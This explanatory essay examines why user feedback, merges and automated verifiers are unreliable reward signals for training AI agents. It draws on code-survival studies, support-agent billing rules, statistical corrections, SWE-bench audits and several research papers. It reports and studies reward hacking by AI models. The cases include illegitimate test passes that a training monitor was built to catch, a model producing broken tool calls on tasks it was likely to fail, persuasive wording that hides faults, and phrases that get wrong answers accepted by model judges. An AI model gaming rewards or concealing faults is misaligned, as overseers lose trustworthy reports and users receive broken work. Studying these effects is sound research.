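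Agents look better in studies of rewriting. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman et al., 2026) followed 648,959 lines and found that agent lines changed at 0.83 times the rate of human lines when each pull request counted equally. In the first 14 days the rates were practically the same, at a ratio of 1.01, so a company that checked after two weeks would have missed the difference. The researchers also repeated the analysis in 88 ways. The direction of the difference was stable for agents that a developer supervises, mostly Copilot. For Devin, which works more independently, 15 of 22 comparisons across repositories suggested that its code changed sooner than human code when every line counted as independent evidence. Only 3 did after the researchers allowed for similarities within a repository.

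The survival of a line of code is also a surrogate for its quality. Developers rewrite good code to add features, and bad code can survive because nobody uses it.

A company may have trouble telling at merge time which pull requests will need a fix. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues compared review time, review comments, number of commits and later changes, and found at most small differences between the pull requests that needed a fix and those that didn't. Across all repositories, the ones that needed a fix had received slightly fewer review comments. But within a repository, among pull requests with similar numbers of files, ten times as many comments went with 2.4 times the odds of a fix. An index based on the pooled data would therefore count comments as a good sign, even though more comments go with higher odds of a fix within a repository.

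The quality of review may matter more than its quantity. In Xia and Miller's data, projects that merged 10 percentage points more of their pull requests without review had about 6% more maintenance on agent code, relative to human code. This fits the idea that approval is more informative when someone has read the code, but the six project characteristics in their model together explained only 6% of the variation between projects.

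### Where early signals work

Online platforms have much more experience with surrogates, and it is fairly encouraging. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and 4 universities. Most participants thought that product changes rarely have opposite effects in the short and long run. Across 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95% of cases. Participants also found it hard to beat the simplest surrogate, an early measurement of the same quantity the company cares about in the long run.

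The exceptions tend to involve quality. Facebook removed quality terms, including the one for clickbait, from its ranking for a random group of users. Most measures of the group's activity were higher after a month, but after two years it was less active than other users. When YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower, watch time fell by 0.5% within three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and grown.

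Agents seem closer to these exceptions, since careful work often takes longer now and brings benefits later. Training on a metric also differs from testing a change. Netflix's figure concerns changes that people designed for some other reason and then measured. Reinforcement learning searches for whatever raises the metric, so it's more likely to find actions like the shopping chatbot's false claims, which raise the rating without helping the user.

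A well-made index can still do better than raw early results. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) used one to choose which customers a company should target, then tested it against actual revenue after 18 months. After the first month, estimates from the index were indistinguishable from those based on the actual revenue. Choosing customers by their revenue in the first one to six months did not detectably improve on the company's existing practice.

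### Checking the surrogate against a few late outcomes

A company can keep using a fast surrogate and follow up a small random sample of jobs to the end. *On the role of surrogates in the efficient estimation of treatment effects* (2020) works out how to combine the two kinds of data. Leaving out some refinements, the estimate is

average prediction for all jobs + average of (actual outcome − prediction) in the sample

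The second term corrects the index. Suppose the new billing agent does 10,000 migrations and the company checks the month-end charges for 400 of them. The index predicts 85.5% success, but actual success in the sample will be about 22.5 points lower than predicted. Subtracting that difference brings the estimate back to 63%.

The better a surrogate predicts the outcome, the more it reduces the margin of error. With the 400 outcomes alone, the margin for the new version would be about 4.7 percentage points. Adding the merges reduces it only to 4.3, because they are a poor predictor of the double charges. For the old version, where the index is accurate, adding the merges reduces the margin from 4.2 points to 2.1.

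The sample has to be random, or the company has to know each job's chance of selection and weight the results accordingly. Customer complaints don't qualify, because they only cover faults that customers noticed.

This correction shows that the new version is worse, but not which actions to discourage. To find those, someone has to examine the roughly 108 merged migrations in the sample that failed, notice the missing check and add it to the index. The sample also takes three weeks to come in, and the company relies on the old index in the meantime. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long-term experiment, even for building and checking surrogates, and that few platforms have run enough of these experiments.

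### Will longer tasks bring clearer feedback?

Jackson and colleagues expect users' feedback to become "less frequent but also crisper" if they come back only to judge finished work. They offer no data yet, but the expectation is reasonable for faults that appear only when the parts are combined. For example, a user can tell whether refunds work by trying the finished migration, but not by looking at one edit to the card-charging code.

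Even when a user reacts to a finished result, the reaction may not match the later outcome. Shoppers in Liang and colleagues' experiment gave their first rating at the end of a complete conversation, and many regretted their purchase minutes later. Users may also miss more in longer tasks. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that, within the same repository, a pull request with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds of needing a fix after the merge.

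## How much of an agent's work never gets a label?

Ratings and merges can mislead, and for most of what an agent does, nobody records a judgement at all. *The Verification Horizon* (June 2026) gives a detailed count of how often this happens with a coding assistant.

### Feedback in 125,528 conversations

The Qwen Team collected conversations between an assistant and senior software engineers at their company, who used it for everyday work such as fixing bugs and adding features. The team divided each conversation into rounds, each made up of one user message and the assistant's complete response. A language model, Qwen-Plus, then read each conversation and marked every user message as positive, negative or neutral about the response before it. The model had to cite the user's own words as evidence. It also recorded its confidence, the reason for any complaint and whether the complaint was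 fair.

| | Result |
|---|---|
| Conversations (trajectories) | 125,528 |
| Annotated rounds | 535,737 |
| User messages after the opening request | 76.6% neutral, 20.0% negative, 3.5% positive |
| Reasons for negative messages | Faulty execution 56.6%, misunderstanding 21.1%, omission 8.9%, doing too much 6.3%, inefficiency 4.9%, poor communication 2.1% |
| Outcome of the whole conversation | Partial success 57.8%, full success 32.6%, failure 8.6%, abandoned 1.0% |
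| Length | Half end within 3 rounds, 90% within 8 |

Of the users' replies, 23.5% contained a judgement, and about six in seven of those judgements were negative. But the last response in a conversation, which is often the finished work, gets no reply. If the count of rounds includes the opening ones, as the labelling instructions suggest, 125,528 of the 535,737 responses, or 23%, had no reply to label. Only about 18% of all responses got a judgement.

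The labelling rules account for some of the neutral messages. The labelling model had to lean towards neutral when a message was ambiguous, and complaints took priority over praise when a message contained both. The team describes a user who moves on to a new requirement as giving implicit approval, but its instructions to the model are stricter. Asking for an unrelated feature counts as neutral, while asking for a new field "based on this data structure" counts as positive, because the user is building on what the assistant produced. The model was highly confident about 81.8% of its negative labels but only 18.7% of its neutral ones.

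A different definition of feedback gives a very different count. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled conversations by hand and counted rephrased requests and requests for missing information as negative feedback. In 34 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with GPT models, 165 of 179 replies contained feedback, though praise was again rare. Given the same job, GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, found only 35.9% of the feedback that people had found. The Qwen Team's labelling model is newer and probably does better, but it may still have labelled some feedback as neutral.

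The team checked that its labels for individual rounds agreed with its labels for whole conversations. In failed conversations, an average of 60.8% of rounds were negative, compared with 7.6% in successful ones. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because the same model produced both labels from the same conversation. The users were professionals who could read the code and explain what was wrong with it. A shop owner using an agent to build a website might notice fewer faults and would probably describe them less precisely.

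### What silence can mean

Suppose the developer in the billing job had read the agent's first pull request, merged it and never replied. The migration might have been fine. Or refunds might have been broken, and the developer fixed them by hand because that took ten minutes and explaining the problem to the agent would have taken longer. The developer might also have given up on the agent and passed the job to a colleague. Or there might be a fault nobody had noticed yet, like the double charges.

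A company that can see the repository can separate some of these cases by comparing the agent's code with what the developer finally committed. Heavy edits suggest that the developer had to fix the code, though the developer may just have changed plans. Many companies can't see what users do after their agent responds. If a customer asks a support agent how to cancel an order and then phones the shop instead, the chat log won't show the call.

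The Qwen Team's data counts 1.0% of conversations as abandoned, which probably leaves out most users who left without saying so. In the team's examples, users announced they were leaving, for instance by saying they would do the job themselves. A user who just closed the window would look the same in the log as a satisfied user.

### Silence counted as success

Many customer-service companies charge by the resolved case, so they have to decide whether a customer's silence counts as a resolution. Intercom's *Fin pricing* sets out the rules for Fin, a support agent that costs $0.99 per outcome. Intercom counts a confirmed resolution when the customer writes something like "that helped". It counts an assumed resolution when the customer leaves after Fin's last answer without asking for more help, and 24 hours of silence is enough. If a frustrated customer leaves, Intercom therefore counts the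 case as resolved unless Fin detects the frustration and passes the case to a person. Intercom cancels the charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help.

If Fin's last message was a clarifying question, though, the same silence counts as an abandoned conversation, which isn't billed. This is a sensible billing rule, but it would be risky to use as a training reward. When a customer didn't reply, the agent would earn full reward for guessing at an answer but nothing for asking a clarifying question.

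Other companies use similar rules. Microsoft's *Analyze conversational agent effectiveness* defines a "Resolved implied" outcome that includes sessions that time out without the user confirming anything. Zendesk's *About automated resolutions for AI agents* describes a stricter rule for its messaging agents. After 72 hours of inactivity, a model also has to confirm that the agent's response was relevant, though a relevant response can still be wrong. Zendesk has since separated "contained" resolutions, where no human got involved, from "verified" ones, where additional signals suggest that the customer was satisfied. According to Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026), the headline rate used to include only verified resolutions and now includes both, so companies that use Zendesk may see it rise without any change in the agent. Zendesk still charges only for verified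 resolutions.

The rule matters more when more people leave silently. In *The AI resolution rate gap*, Jovanović counted 29,003 support conversations handled by Outlearn, a competitor of these companies. The agent closed 45.9% without human help and handed 5.7% to a person. In the other 48.4%, the visitor left or stopped replying. Counting silence as success would give a resolution rate of 94.3%. Outlearn has an interest in making its rivals' figures look inflated, and nobody outside the company has checked its own. Customers also may not consider every case the agent closed to be solved. Jovanović also read the public pages of twelve vendors in September 2026. Ten gave a resolution rate, but only three of those defined a resolution, and none gave the number of conversations behind the rate.

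In *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, bosbeest (2025), an Intercom customer, reviewed four weeks of tickets. Fin had taken part in 40, and Intercom had marked 16 of them as resolved, but bosbeest judged that Fin hadn't solved 9 of those 16. That leaves 7 of 40 solved, or 17.5%, although the post gives the figure as 12.5%. Forty tickets from one unhappy customer can't show how often this happens elsewhere. In reply, Intercom's staff clarified that a case can count as resolved even if a human colleague steps in after Fin's answer, as long as the customer hasn't asked for more help.

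A company can learn about some of the mistakes from customers who come back, but only if it recognises them as returning customers. In a 2026 post on Intercom's forum, *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel*, a user points out that the correction covers people who reopen the same conversation, so the count may not change when someone phones or sends a new email.

### Estimating success when bad work gets more labels

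Suppose an agent completes 1,000 tasks, of which 700 are good. Users praise 4% of the good work and complain about 40% of the bad, and for now we assume this feedback is always right.

| | Good work | Bad work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise | 28 | 0 | 28 |
| Complaint | 0 | 120 | 120 |
| Silence | 672 | 180 | 852 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

If the company looks only at labelled tasks, it will find 28 successes out of 148, or 19%. If it also counts every unlabelled task as a success, it will find 880 out of 1,000, or 88%. The true rate is 70%. The same two methods would give 15% and 80% for the Qwen Team's user replies.

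Both fail because the labels are missing not at random, which means that whether a task gets a label depends on what the label would have been. A bad task is ten times as likely as a good one to get a label. If a server had instead lost 85% of the labels at random, the remaining ones would still show about 70% success. Collecting more data of the same kind won't help, because with a million tasks the company would get 19% and 88% again, with smaller margins of error.

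Statisticians can correct for this with inverse-propensity weighting. The propensity is the probability that a task gets a label. If it is 4%, each labelled task stands for 1/0.04 = 25 similar tasks, most of them unlabelled. In general,

estimated success rate = Σ(yᵢ / eᵢ) / Σ(1 / eᵢ)

where the sums cover the labelled tasks, yᵢ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and eᵢ is the task's propensity. The 28 praised tasks have a weight of 25 each, which gives 700. The 120 complaints have a weight of 1/0.4 = 2.5 each, which gives 300. The estimate is 700/1,000, or 70%.

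The weights make the estimate noisy. If the company repeated the 1,000 tasks, the number of praised ones would typically vary by about 5, which would change the estimated number of good tasks by about 130. A user who writes "thanks" out of politeness after a bad job adds 25 false successes to the estimate. Using these weights in training would make training noisy too, because a single thank-you would count 25 times as much as an unweighted one.

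The bigger problem is that the company doesn't know the 4% and 40% response rates. To calculate them, it would need to know how many of the silent tasks were good, which is what it is trying to find out. Its logs contain only the overall response rate, 14.8%. Weighting each label by 1/0.148 would leave the estimate at 19%, because every label would get the same weight.

A company would normally estimate the propensities from things it can observe, such as the type of job or how often a user leaves ratings. This corrects for differences between users and between jobs, but it works fully only if good and bad work are equally likely to get a label among similar users with similar jobs. That condition fails when people complain about bad work more than they praise good work. Praise can also come from unusual users. Liu and colleagues looked at the praised prompts in LMSYS, a collection of chats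 from a site where people compare models, and found many users who were praising the model to encourage it to do something harmful.

Without more information, the counts fit very different success rates:

| True success rate | Share of good work praised | Share of bad work complained about |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 7.0% | 20% |
| 70% | 4.0% | 40% |
| 85% | 3.3% | 80% |

Every row has 28 pieces of praise and 120 complaints. Those counts are consistent with any success rate from 2.8%, if every task without feedback failed, to 88%, if they all succeeded.

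The company can narrow this range by checking some of the silent tasks. If it picks 100 of the 852 at random and has someone review them carefully, about 79 should turn out to be good. Applying that share to all the silent tasks and adding the 28 praised ones gives an estimate of 70%, with a margin of roughly 7 points. The sample has to be random, as with the follow-up of late outcomes, so a survey that users can ignore doesn't work as well. The reviewer also has to be able to tell whether the work is good, and in the billing job even a careful reviewer might have missed the double charges.

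### When the agent affects who complains

The wrong success rate doesn't always spoil the training. Suppose praise earns a reward of +1, a complaint −1 and silence 0. Good work then averages 0.04 and bad work −0.40, so training still favors good work, though it needs more data. Good work also scores higher if silence counts as success and earns +1. It then averages 1, while bad work averages 0.2 because 60% of bad tasks get +1 and 40% get −1.

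But this assumes that users react the same way whatever the agent does. Suppose a new version does worse work but explains it so confidently that users notice fewer of its faults. Suppose also that users praise 4% of good work from either version.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Actual success | 70% | 60% |
| Bad work that gets a complaint | 40% | 20% |
| Success among labelled tasks | 19% | 23% |
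| Success if silence counts as success | 88% | 92% |

The new version looks better either way. It also looks better if silence counts as zero, with an average reward of −0.056 compared with −0.092 for the old version. Even inverse-propensity weighting ranks the two versions incorrectly if the company uses the old version's response rates for the new one. The company would then estimate 80 × 2.5 = 200 bad tasks in 1,000 when there are 400, and a success rate of 75%.

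Training can favour hidden failures even if the model doesn't understand any of this. Anything that makes a complaint less likely raises the reward, whether it fixes the fault or makes it harder to see. Discarding unlabelled attempts can create the same incentive. Cursor found that its model learned to produce broken tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because the trainers were discarding attempts with broken calls.

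### One attempt and no comparison

Even when a live task gets a label, there are no other attempts at the same task to compare it with. If a model passes a prepared task three times and fails it once, the difference must come from the attempts or from chance, because the task was the same each time. But a complaint about a live task could mean that the agent worked badly, that the job was very hard or that the user complains about everything.

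The first thing missing is the group baseline. Perhaps surprisingly, the crude replacement, a running average of past rewards, doesn't bias the average update if the data is on-policy. For any situation,

Σₐ π(a) ∇ log π(a) = 0

where π(a) is the probability of action a and ∇ log π(a) is the direction that makes the action more likely. The probabilities have to add up to 1, so raising one lowers the others. If the trainer adds the same constant to the reward of every action, the extra pushes cancel out on average. But they cancel only over many attempts, and until then they are noise.

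Suppose half of an agent's jobs are easy, with a 95% success rate, and half are hard, with a 45% success rate, so the average success rate is 70%. If the trainer subtracts a single baseline of 0.70 from every reward, the squared advantage averages 0.21. If it subtracts 0.95 for easy jobs and 0.45 for hard ones, the squared advantage averages about 0.15. Other things equal, training with the single baseline takes about 1.4 times as many jobs to get an equally precise update, and the difference grows as jobs vary more in difficulty.

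The second thing missing is the result of any action the agent didn't take. In the billing job, the agent wrote retry code without a check for repeated charges. The company can eventually learn from customers' complaints that this was a mistake, but not what would have happened if the agent had added the check or asked the reviewer how the payment service handles timeouts. Similar jobs can show this only if the agent acted differently on some of them. If the agent left out the check in every migration, the logs contain no example of the better choice.

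### Substitutes for the missing attempts

Instead of a general average, the trainer can subtract a learned value estimate, which is predicted by a second model like the one PPO uses. In the example above, the second model would learn to predict about 0.95 for easy jobs and 0.45 for hard ones. It can also learn that a certain customer complains about everything, so another complaint from them has little effect. But the second model learns from the same incomplete labels. If silence counts as success, it learns how likely users are to stay silent. It also has to be updated for each new version of the agent, which adds work. To fill in the results of other actions, it would have to predict rewards for actions the agent rarely or never took, and those predictions are its least reliable.

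A batch average is cheaper. The Qwen Team uses one in a method called Span-KTO, which outperformed ordinary fine-tuning in the team's tests. A span is the assistant's complete response to one user request. For each span with a positive or negative label, the trainer calculates how much more likely the response has become since training began:

r = Σₜ [log π_new(yₜ) − log π_start(yₜ)]

where yₜ is each token in the response, and each probability takes account of everything before that token. The trainer compares r with a running average of r over recent batches. It then pushes the r of praised responses above that average and the r of criticised ones below it, so a single labelled response is enough and the method doesn't need a second attempt at the same task.

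This average measures how far the model has moved, not how hard the job was, so it doesn't distinguish a careless mistake on an easy job from a good attempt at a nearly impossible one. The method also trains the model to imitate the neutral responses, which are the majority. That keeps useful material in the training data, but the model also imitates faulty work that nobody complained about.

Users sometimes create a pair of attempts to compare by rejecting a response and getting a better one. The Qwen Team found 9,253 of these pairs, about one for every 14 conversations. The user had to reply to the second response without rejecting it, but didn't have to praise it. The model also had the user's complaint to work from when it wrote the second response. Liu and colleagues used a reward model, which scores responses, to compare the original answers in LMSYS with the answers users got after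 giving negative feedback. The later answer scored higher 58% of the time when the reward model was given the feedback, but 25% of the time when it wasn't. A correction may therefore fit the user's follow-up without being a better answer to the original request.

A company can also collect two attempts at the same task from the start. The LMSYS site asks users to rank two answers from anonymous models. Users can compare short answers directly this way, but few developers would want to review two versions of a billing migration, and the agent would have to do all the work twice.

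The closest substitute for a group is to replay the task in a copied environment. The current model tries the job several times, as it would a prepared task, and the attempts show what other actions would have led to, to the extent that the copy is accurate. Four replays of the billing job would take about 550 tool calls. The company would also need a stand-in for the payment service, since it can't charge real customers again for each replay. If it hasn't saved the files and settings before the agent starts changing them, it may be unable to rebuild them.

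Replaying a task doesn't show how the user would have reacted to the new attempts. The reviewer saw only the original pull request, so the company needs another way to score the new ones, such as tests, a simulated user or a person paid to review them. A test based on the reviewer's comment would check refunds in all four attempts, but it wouldn't catch an attempt that broke something the original got right.

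## Are users' reactions less accurate than a verifier?

The arithmetic about silence was based on the assumption that praise and complaints are always right. In the billing job, the reviewer correctly pointed out that refunds still went through the old service, but then approved code that charged some customers twice. The tests in the prepared version also catch the refund fault and miss the double charges.

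A label made from a user's reaction can be wrong in more ways than a test result can. The user may misjudge the work, or the program that reads the user's reply may misclassify it. A judgement that is right for one user may also not hold for another.

### Reading what the user meant

To find out how reliably people can recognise feedback, Liu and colleagues labelled every user message after the opening request in 109 conversations, 75 from LMSYS and 34 from WildChat. Each message got one of six labels: praise, a rephrased request, a complaint with a correction, a complaint without one, a request for missing information, or no feedback. Two of the researchers labelled about 54 of the conversations separately, and the team measured how well they agreed using Cohen's kappa:

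κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two people each mark 80% of messages as feedback. They would agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of messages by chance. If they agree on 90%, kappa is 0.22 / 0.32 = 0.69. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

The two researchers' agreement scores were 0.70 on whether a message contained feedback, 0.74 on whether it was praise, a complaint or neither, and 0.60 on the full set of six labels. So they usually agreed about whether a user was unhappy, but less often about the kind of complaint. They had read the same guidelines and worked on the same project, so two people without that shared background would probably agree less.

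GPT-4o-mini did much worse. It missed most of the feedback and was right about only 61.1% of the messages it flagged. Taken at face value, 61.1% is lower than random flagging would score, because 271 of the 327 replies (83%) contained feedback by the researchers' count. This suggests that the model was applying a different definition of feedback, not just missing subtle cases.

Later studies use newer models for this job. The Qwen Team used Qwen-Plus, and *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) used a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. These models probably interpret users' messages better, but using a stronger model doesn't settle what should count as a complaint. Suppose an assistant builds a login page with one login method, and the user asks for another. Under the instructions in *The Verification Horizon*, the message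 is neutral if the user is only adding a preference they hadn't mentioned before, and negative if they are rejecting what the assistant built. Two developers could easily send the same message and mean different things.

### Does a complaint lead to a better answer?

Liu and colleagues also tested whether complaints are useful for training. They used GPT-4o-mini to write new answers to requests whose original answers had drawn complaints, then fine-tuned two small, older models on 20,000 conversations with the new answers. In one version, they gave GPT-4o-mini only the request, and in the other they added the original answer and the complaint.

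GPT-4 scored the results on two benchmarks. MT-Bench has 80 fairly short two-part questions written by people, while WildBench has longer, more complex requests from real users.

| Model trained and source of conversations | MT-Bench, without complaint | MT-Bench, with complaint | WildBench, without complaint | WildBench, with complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, LMSYS | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
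| Vicuna-7B, WildChat | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral-7B, LMSYS | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| Mistral-7B, WildChat | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Using the complaint raised the score in three of the four cases on MT-Bench and made no real difference in the fourth. On WildBench, it lowered the score every time. The researchers suggest that WildBench requests already spell out what the user wants, so a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes may follow the request less closely.

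Requests that drew complaints weren't especially useful for training either. Training on GPT-4o-mini's answers to them gave lower WildBench scores than training on its answers to randomly chosen requests, though two of the four differences were tiny.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that user feedback is useful but that model judges fail to detect its benefit. They had a model revise a faulty answer twice, once with the user's feedback and once without. A second model, which could see the feedback, checked whether each revision had fixed the fault. A judge model compared the two revisions without seeing the feedback.

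The researchers did this with two kinds of data. For the first, they planted 2,000 faults in answers to 500 difficult prompts and generated the feedback themselves. In one example, they removed the condition from a database command, so it deleted every user instead of only the inactive ones. For the second, they took 1,000 cases of feedback from real conversations. The last column below covers only the cases where the revision with feedback fixed the fault and the other revision didn't.

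| Revising model and data | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Judge chose the fixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, planted faults | 86.3% | 95.6% | 54.6% of 205 |
| Qwen3-8B, planted faults | 49.2% | 80.8% | 80.8% of 574 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, real feedback | 70% | 89% | 34.0% of 215 |
| Qwen3-8B, real feedback | 26% | 53% | 54.0% of 274 |

Vague feedback also helped. Qwen3-8B fixed 59.5% of planted faults when told only that the answer was wrong, compared with 49.2% when it got no feedback. A thumbs down carries about as much information, so even a crude reaction may help.

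When the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared an original answer with a copy that differed only in the planted fault, it chose the original at least 96.6% of the time. Comparing two revisions was harder because they differ in many other ways. Revisions made without feedback contained more changes to tone and formatting, which the judge seems to have favored.

Judges also did worse on faults they couldn't fix themselves. As a judge, Gemini 3 Flash chose the fixed answer 87.7% of the time when it could fix the fault without feedback, and 72.2% of the time when it needed the feedback. If this holds more generally, a company that uses a model to filter users' complaints may throw out the most useful ones.

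The real data has a serious weakness, however. When the second model and a person each judged whether a fault had been fixed, their agreement (kappa) was 0.81 for planted faults but only 0.24 for real feedback, based on 63 cases. If both said "fixed" 80% of the time, a kappa of 0.24 would mean they agreed on about 76% of cases, compared with 68% by chance. Many of the 215 cases in the table may therefore be mislabelled, so the judge may sometimes have been right when it chose the other answer.

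The judge's own choices also suggest that the verdicts on real faults are unreliable. The judge preferred Gemini's revision with feedback in 32.5% of all the real cases, and in 34.0% of those where only that revision had supposedly fixed the fault. We would expect such a small difference if the verdicts were mostly noise, but also if the judge couldn't see the faults. For planted faults, where the verdicts are reliable, the preference doubled from 27.2% across all cases to 54.6% where only that revision had fixed the fault. The planted faults are therefore much better evidence that judges overlook real improvements, since the judge failed to choose the fixed answer in 45% of those cases.

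The comparison of 89% with 70% also favors feedback, because the model that checked the revisions judged them against the user's feedback, which only one of the two revising attempts had seen. With planted faults this is fine, because the feedback is correct by design. With real users, the figure measures how often the model did what the user asked, which is an improvement only if the user was right.

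We therefore can't tell whether Liu and colleagues' disappointing WildBench scores came from the feedback or from GPT-4's judgement of it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues didn't train any models, although they expect their result to carry over to training.

### Was the user right?

The Qwen Team reports that 98.9% of users' evaluations in its coding conversations were reasonable, but Qwen-Plus made that judgment, and the same model had labelled the users' replies as praise or complaints.

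Qwen-Plus had to judge whether each user's evaluation matched the assistant's actual performance. In one example from its instructions, a user unfairly blames the assistant for failing to read a file that another program has locked. In another, a user approves a function that will never stop running, and the instructions warn against training on that approval. But Qwen-Plus couldn't run code, and the team had removed lengthy tool output from the conversations so that the model would focus on the exchange between user and assistant. It would have had little chance of noticing when a user approved code with a hidden fault.

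The instructions also ask for a fairness rating on neutral replies, which are about three quarters of the total. If the 98.9% includes them, it mostly covers messages in which the user hadn't evaluated anything. The figure for complaints is more useful, and the model rated about 0.8% of them as unfair to the assistant. That's plausible for senior engineers complaining about code they can read, but it would be more convincing if a person had checked a sample by running the code.

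Praise can be accurate and still be a bad training label. Liu and colleagues found that requests that drew praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones, in both LMSYS and WildChat. Users who praised the model for going along with improper requests were right that it had done what they wanted, but the company presumably doesn't want to train it to go along with such requests more often. Collecting more praise or detecting it more accurately won't fix this.

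Other feedback is right only for the person who gave it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should have been vegan. They used Gemini 3 Flash to classify whether each piece of real feedback would improve the answer for anyone asking the same question, and 47.9% met that test. A person who reviewed 165 of these decisions agreed with 86.1%. So about half the feedback could mislead a model that applies it to everyone, even if every user was right about their own case. Some of this feedback could still be useful for adapting an agent to a particular person or project.

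### Correct work that fails the check

Verifiers make mistakes even in mathematics, where it's usually clear whether an answer is correct. A rule-based checker takes the final answer from a solution and compares it with a stored answer. It might reject 12/36 because the stored answer is 1/3, or reject a correct answer because the model put it in a sentence.

Over 38% of the answers that a rule-based checker rejected in one training dataset were correct, according to the study that introduced TinyV, a small language model for checking answers. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) cite this result in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*.

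The 38% is the share of rejections that were wrong. It is easily confused with the false negative rate, which is the share of correct answers that the checker rejects. Suppose a checker marks 1,000 answers, everything it accepts is correct, and 38% of its rejections are wrong. If it rejects 500 answers, 190 of those are correct, so the false negative rate is 190 out of 690 correct answers, or 28%. If it rejects only 200, 76 of those are correct, and the rate is 76 out of 876, or 9%.

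Trainers can estimate this rate by giving a random sample of rejected answers to a second checker. Cai and colleagues do this during training, with TinyV as the second checker. Suppose the rule-based checker accepts 600 answers and rejects 400, and TinyV checks 40 of the rejected answers and marks 10 as correct. That suggests the rule-based checker wrongly rejected about 100 of roughly 700 correct answers, a false negative rate of about 14%. The estimate assumes that TinyV's judgments are right and that the rule-based checker never accepts a wrong answer.

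Code is harder to check because there are usually many correct ways to write it. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark for coding agents, takes its tasks from real GitHub projects and its tests from the pull requests that solved them. A test written for one solution may reject another that works equally well. To reduce such problems, OpenAI had people check the tasks and select 500 of them, which it released with *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024).

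Many faults got through anyway. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (February 2026) reports an audit of the 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every fault they flagged. They found that 59.4% of these problems had faults in their tests or descriptions serious enough to make them extremely difficult or impossible to solve.

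That's about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set. The real share of faulty tasks could be higher, because the audit didn't cover the 362 problems that o3 solved consistently, and some of their tests may be too easy.

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests enforced details that the description didn't require. One test that OpenAI describes, for a Python tool, begins by loading a function called "get_annotation". If an agent gives the function another name, the test fails before checking what the code does. In another 18.8%, the tests covered work that the description left out. One pull request in a mathematics library fixed three problems, but the benchmark's description mentioned only one. Models often fixed that one correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

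OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. An independent audit of the whole set, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable because they were ambiguous or their tests were too narrow. Some tests required the exact class names the original developers had chosen. The two estimates aren't directly comparable, since a task can be broken without being unsolvable.

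According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the faults arose because the tasks came from real software projects. This makes sense, because developers on a project can ask each other what a vague request means. The Qwen Team found the same problem when it reviewed tasks of this kind by hand. One instruction was just "do-while loop", but the tests also required support for an unrelated operator. Another referred to comments in a private Slack channel. A third was for code to delete a dataset, and its test required a message containing the original developer's typo.

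Benchmarks also tend to get more scrutiny than training tasks, which companies generate automatically in much larger numbers. The Qwen Team built an agent that looks for bad tasks by reading the instructions, exploring the code and running commands. Measured against human labels, its F1 score was over 90 out of 100 for judging whether an instruction was clear, but at most 81 for judging whether the tests matched the instruction. An F1 score combines the share of relevant tasks the agent found with the share of its picks that were correct. So an automated check of the tests still leaves a fair number of errors.

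### Wrong work that passes

If the verifier is a language model, the wording of an answer can matter more than its content. Cai and colleagues cite research in which model judges, including GPT-4o, accepted wrong answers 35% to 66.8% of the time when the answers opened with "Let's solve this problem step by step". GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current judges may make this mistake less often. But reinforcement learning would reward a model for finding any phrases that still get wrong answers accepted.

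An agent's wording doesn't affect test results, but tests may check the wrong thing. In one task that the Qwen Team examined, a Python package failed to load when an optional component was missing. The tests checked unrelated physics calculations, so the result didn't depend on whether the agent had fixed the problem.

An agent can also pass good tests without doing the task properly, for instance by copying an existing solution. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing what it was meant to encourage. The Qwen Team trained a coding model with and without a monitor that penalised such attempts, and compared the two on three versions of SWE-bench.

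| Average share of all attempts | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed legitimately | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed illegitimately | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed in total | 68.79% | 61.09% |

Without the monitor, about 42% of all passes were illegitimate, and on SWE-bench Verified more than half were. The total pass rate was higher without the monitor, so anyone who looked only at the test results would have chosen the worse model.

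The monitor that penalised the model during training also counted the illegitimate passes afterwards, which weakens this result. Training may have taught the model to avoid the methods that the monitor recognised, while other methods went uncounted. The team tried to prevent this by having another agent review samples of the model's work and update the monitor. Even so, the 0.56% is best read as the share that the monitor could detect, and an independent reviewer might find more.

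### What a second run can catch

These percentages measure different things, such as rejected answers, difficult benchmark problems or flagged messages, so nobody could use them to rank users against verifiers in general. It's more useful to ask whether a company can find and correct each kind of error.

Some errors are random, and running the verifier again will reveal them. The Qwen Team had a model score web pages five times from the same recordings of a browser using them. One coding model's rating varied by 26 points between the highest and lowest runs, although the gap between that model and a stronger one was only about 40 points. Averaging five runs would cut the typical error by more than half.

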